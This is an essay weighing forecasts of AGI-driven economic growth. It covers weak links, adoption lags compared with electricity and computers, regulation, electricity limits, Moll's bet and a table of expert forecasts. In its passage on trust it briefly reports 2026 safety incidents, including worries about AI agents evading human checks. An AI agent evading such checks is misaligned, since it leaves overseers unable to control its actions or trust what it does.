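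**Some services are valuable because a person provides them.** Many people would pay to watch a human footballer rather than a faster robot, and some patients will want a human nurse even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Suppose such services make up 5 per cent of spending and machines do everything else for nothing. Displaced workers could move into these services, so with σ at 0.3 output could rise about 70-fold before the shortage of people stopped it. Growth of 30 per cent a year would take 16 years to reach that limit. A preference for human service on this scale would therefore limit how long explosive growth could last, but would not prevent it from starting. If people wanted half of what they buy to come from other people, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 2.7-fold, which growth of 30 per cent a year would reach in less than four years.

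## How quickly the gains would arrive

Weak links limit how much AGI could eventually add to output, but growth also depends on how long people take to put AGI to use. If AGI doubled output, it would add about 7 percentage points a year to growth over ten years, but less than 2 points a year over forty.

The delay between a new ability and higher measured output has four parts. Developers have to turn the ability into a product. Firms, public bodies and households have to start using it, which economists call diffusion. They then have to reorganise their work around it. Finally, the gains have to show up in the output figures.

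Say an insurance company takes 20 days to settle a claim for a damaged car. Its staff work on the claim for two days and spend the other 18 waiting for photographs, a garage's estimate and a manager's signature. If AI does the staff's work instantly, the customer still waits 18 days. To settle the claim in three days, the company would have to let the AI deal with the garage directly and approve small payments itself. Managers would lose some authority, and someone would have to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment.

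### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. A typical factory then had one steam engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shaft, and gained little. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. But this often required a new building, and American factories had no productivity boom until the 1920s. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electrification took 40 years. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) cites an estimate that electrification took about 30 years to raise productivity.

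Businesses bought their first computers in the 1950s, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Solow remarked on the missing productivity gains in 1987, and the gains appeared in the statistics only in the mid-1990s, as Liang (2026) notes in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*. American output per hour then grew by roughly 3 per cent a year until the burst faded in the early 2000s, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

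AI Frontiers estimates that the gains from computers took 20 years to arrive, but the figure depends on the starting date. The delay was about 14 years from IBM's personal computer and more than 40 from the first business machines. For AI, 20 years from the release of ChatGPT is 2042, but ChatGPT wasn't AGI, so the count for AGI arguably hasn't begun. But firms that have spent years tidying their data and writing rules for chatbots will have done some of the work AGI requires.

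### Current adoption

Goldman Sachs economists, whose 2023 forecast Cunningham summarises, say that productivity booms usually begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. American firms could reach that share much sooner with AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The share will reach 50 per cent in early 2031 if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in spring 2029 if it keeps growing at the same monthly percentage rate.

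But a firm with a single chatbot subscription counts as an AI user, much as a factory with electric lights in the office would have counted as electrified. Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 1.5 per cent to GDP over ten years, says firms are still working out how to redesign workflows and teams around it (Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*).

Reorganisation can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them to redesigning its work for two years. Its measured output falls by about a tenth, because statisticians don't count most of what those ten produce. If the new arrangement then lets the same 100 people produce 30 per cent more than before, a graph of productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* describes this J-curve and warns that a slow start shows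 neither that AI has failed nor that a leap is coming.

Spending on data centres can raise GDP before anyone uses them. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs economists put the figure at zero, because the country imported so much of the equipment. Any growth from this spending lasts only as long as the spending keeps rising. Moyo's *AI引发的经济放缓阴影* warns that the economy could slow because companies increasingly fund the investment with debt and new shares instead of their own cash.

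According to research covered in the newsletter Import AI, the "AI economy" in the United States is growing by 2,000 per cent a year, yet this growth is hard to see in GDP. The AI economy's small size can explain much of this. If an industry makes up 0.01 per cent of the economy, growth of 2,000 per cent adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth that year. But a second such year would add about 4 points, so either the industry's growth would slow sharply or people would soon notice it.

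### Whether AGI would shorten the wait

Unlike electricity, AGI wouldn't require most offices to install new machines, because they already have computers and internet connections. Reorganising work is also largely intellectual work, so AGI could study how the insurer handles claims, write software to connect its old databases, and train the staff. AI Frontiers adds that AI might automate compliance with regulations. A commenter on the forum post *On not feeling the AGI* argues that current language models need people to manage them carefully, but a real AGI would itself push to make things work, so its effects would be almost instant.

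This is a good reason to expect most firms to start using AGI within months, but a weaker one to expect them to reorganise that fast. AGI could design a perfect claims process in an afternoon, but the managers who would lose authority would still have to accept it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes organisational and political change as a separate possible weak link, and forecasts that large effects will take a few decades.

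A better argument for quick gains is that old firms don't have to change if new ones can replace them. Someone could start an accountancy firm run by AGI, with nothing to reorganise, and undercut existing firms. But customers are often slow to switch. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and online shopping still makes up less than a fifth of American retail sales. It would also be hard to set up a rival to a tax office or an electricity grid.

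**Law and liability** could hold AGI back most in medicine, where regulators and insurers have to approve it first. According to AI Frontiers, American law hasn't settled who pays when software misses a tumour. AGI could complete the paperwork within an hour, but it would still have to wait for a licensing board that meets once a month, and the board might want a year of results from real patients first.

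Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that regulation could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30 per cent, according to Cunningham. The estimate depends on their guess that the rules would halve AI's reach in the affected work.

Rivalry between countries may weaken such rules, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued, but some country has to pull ahead first, and its own rules might prevent it from doing so. The pressure to relax rules would also be weaker for services that people must buy locally. If Singapore automated its nursing homes, French nursing homes wouldn't lose customers.

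Trust matters more as AI takes on more work. An AGI that reorganises a company needs access to its contracts, customer records and bank accounts, far more than a chatbot needs to draft letters. Firms have reasons to hesitate before granting that access. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* mentions several serious safety incidents in 2026, including one at OpenAI after which reviewers worried about how agents might evade human checks.

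**Electricity** could limit how many copies of AGI people can run. A top AI chip and its cooling use roughly one kilowatt. If AGI needed that much for each job it took over, taking over 100 million American jobs would require 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the country's average electricity use today. More efficient chips would reduce this, but power stations take years to build. Local opposition could also lead companies to cancel data centres. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* lists limits on data centre construction among the developments that could overturn its optimistic view of the industry.

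**Developers' pauses** have been short so far. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Pauses like these delay new abilities by weeks and don't stop firms from adopting the models already on sale. Invesco expects adoption to keep growing as prices fall, even if frontier development slows. An industry-wide slowdown of several years would matter more.

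My guess is that AGI would transform software and other lightly regulated office work within a few years, and that hospitals, schools and government would take a decade or more. That is much faster than the change electricity brought. But growth in the whole economy would build up over many years, because industries would reorganise at different times.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. They think growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, although they call the uncertainty enormous. They agree that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace workers. But for double-digit growth to happen in practice, they say, five assumptions all have to hold:

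- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that spending will shift to a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value because a human provides them. He compares this shift with the earlier move of 40 per cent of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

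A lack of buyers could also hold back growth. If AGI replaced most workers, most people might have little money, while the owners of the machines might already have everything they wanted. Firms would then cut production and investment, and output could fall even though the economy could produce more, as Imas explains in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. I find this obstacle less convincing. Rich owners could spend their money on more data centres, factories or spacecraft, all of which count towards GDP, and governments could tax these owners and give the money to everyone else.

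Cyber incidents would have to be enormous to slow growth much. To cut American growth from 15 per cent to 10 per cent for one year, attacks would have to reduce output by around $1.5 trillion, and the losses would have to keep growing to hold growth at 10 per cent.

A few years of double-digit growth don't seem to require explosive technological progress. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Growth in that scenario still reaches 15 per cent a year, because AI takes over so much existing work. They left out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the true effect on research could be larger. Moll and Imas cite the same scenarios in support of their view, since only the extreme one reaches double digits.

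The best reply to Moll and Imas is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which argues that if AI did automate everything, most economists' growth forecasts would be wrong by a factor of ten. It points out that the American economy is currently far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest, because it has too many services and consumer goods and too little mining and heavy manufacturing. Changing the mix would take several years with present methods. The United States made a comparable shift in the Second World War, though under government orders. But the paper assumes full automation, which Moll and Imas doubt will come quickly. It shows that growth could be very fast once everything is automated, but not how soon that would happen.

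### The bet

Moll has also bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

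At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking for the fast side if it thinks such growth has more than a 20 per cent chance, and for the other side if it thinks the chance is lower. MacAskill may therefore agree with Moll that growth of 15 per cent is unlikely. Albanie and Cohen probably need a chance somewhat above 20 per cent, because money would be worth less to them if everyone were getting rich.

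The bet doesn't test the whole disagreement. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely, but Moll would still win if the economy grew by 12 per cent a year for five years, which would make it 76 per cent larger.

### The forecasts compared

Karger and colleagues conducted the most detailed survey of expert opinion, questioning 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and then for forecasts under a rapid-progress scenario. In that scenario, by 2030, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. Even if it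 happened, their median forecast for growth was only 3.5 per cent a year.

Musk's forecast is the easiest to check in the near future. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double US GDP growth to 4 per cent in 2027 (The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*).

| Forecast | Growth or GDP | Condition | Horizon | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | AI keeps advancing rapidly | No fixed date | Runs Anthropic, which is about to sell shares to the public |
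| Musk | About 4% in the US | None | 2027 | His companies sell AI |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% a year; GDP 32% higher than without AI | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 2030 | Anthropic's institute published the scenarios |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | GDP 8.3% higher than without AI | Gains similar to those that banks and consultancies forecast in 2023 | 2030 | As above |
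| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI | Gains slightly above Acemoglu's estimate | 2030 | As above |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | AI capabilities keep growing explosively | Next 10–15 years | Moll has bet $40,000 against 15% growth |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 3.5% a year | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2050 | Mostly no AI to sell, but reputations tied to existing theory |
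| The same economists | 2.5% a year | None | 2050 | As above |

Anthropic has a more direct interest in the scenarios than the paper's cover suggests. Charles Jones, one of the five people who wrote it, took leave from Stanford to become a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his own paper on the subject. Still, the paper doesn't read like advertising, because two of its three scenarios are far less exciting than what Anthropic's chief executive tells investors.

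Some forecasts are much higher than any in the table. *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, describes a scenario with growth of 50 per cent in 2032 and an average of 100 per cent through 2037. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, finds the scenario's economics absurd, though its writer accepts that AGI may come soon.

Forecasters also disagree about what counts as a large effect. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) calls the hope of faster growth an illusion and argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, a 20 percent gain would nearly double American growth, which Musk predicts and considers good news.

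### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2 per cent of the variance in forecasts (how widely they spread around their average), according to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. Agreement about AI capabilities would therefore barely reduce the spread. Suppose half the forecasts assume slow AI progress and average 2.5 per cent growth, while the other half assume rapid progress and average 3.5 per cent. If the difference between the two groups accounts for 5.2 per cent of the variance, a typical forecast is still about 2 percentage points from its own group's average.

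The 5.2 per cent figure applies only to the scenarios that Karger and colleagues offered, so it leaves out disagreement about systems far more capable than those in their rapid scenario. The two kinds of disagreement also overlap. For example, whether AGI could persuade a hospital to reorganise depends on both how capable AGI is and how hospitals work.

Pairs of forecasters differ in how much they disagree about AI and how much about the economy. Amodei and Moll both expect very rapid progress in AI, so nearly all their disagreement is about the economy. Acemoglu and Korinek disagree much more about AI. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu thinks work without a clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, will be hard to automate, while Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty and AI will keep mastering harder ones. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional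 Is Intelligence?* leans towards Acemoglu's view, arguing that AI has gained little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding. A country that trained everyone in mathematics wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't want much of it.

The two camps may also start from different beliefs about growth, which Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests is why they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, so economists want strong evidence before they expect a different rate.

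Earlier predictions of faster growth have failed. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) points out that an economist in the late 1960s, when education was expanding and computers were helping to design better computers, could reasonably have predicted that growth would double. It slumped in the 1970s instead. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* shows that this fits the figures from 2002 to 2024 badly. Neither case involved machines that could replace workers in nearly everything, so they are better evidence against confident predictions in general than against large effects from AGI.

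The economists' 3.5 per cent is hard to explain by delay alone, though. Their forecast extends to 2050, twenty years after AI and robots reach the abilities in the rapid scenario. Some of them pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, but a delay as long as the one for computers would be over by 2050. Growth that slow would require a delay closer to electricity's 40 years, severe weak links even with capable robots, or heavy losses from an ageing population and trade wars, which some of them also mentioned. Their 80 per cent range for growth in that scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year, so Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent is possible but well outside what they expect.

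### What each side expects by 2030

The economists expect growth in 2030 to stay close to its historical trend. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 59.1 per cent by 2030. The public expects more from AI than the economists do. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how capable, widespread and useful AI would become, and the median answers implied GDP about 8 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI.

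If people who expect very fast growth are right, something like the extreme scenario should appear by 2030. Wages would be a clearer sign of it than GDP, because building data centres can raise GDP by itself. In that scenario, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher. AI Frontiers would count falling pay for copywriters alongside steady pay for nurses and tradespeople as evidence for Acemoglu's view. But a large enough gap between office and manual pay would fit the extreme scenario better.

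AI Frontiers also recommends watching whether AI use spreads beyond technology and finance into regulated industries such as health care. If adoption stalls there while the technology keeps improving, rules and institutions are probably the main obstacle. If adoption spreads quickly, the fast-growth view becomes more plausible, even before the effects appear in GDP.

Growth figures for 2026 and 2027 won't help much in judging how quickly the gains will arrive, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues barely diverge until after 2027. Governments have to plan their budgets before then. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its main forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, mistaking it for a lasting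 one could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.
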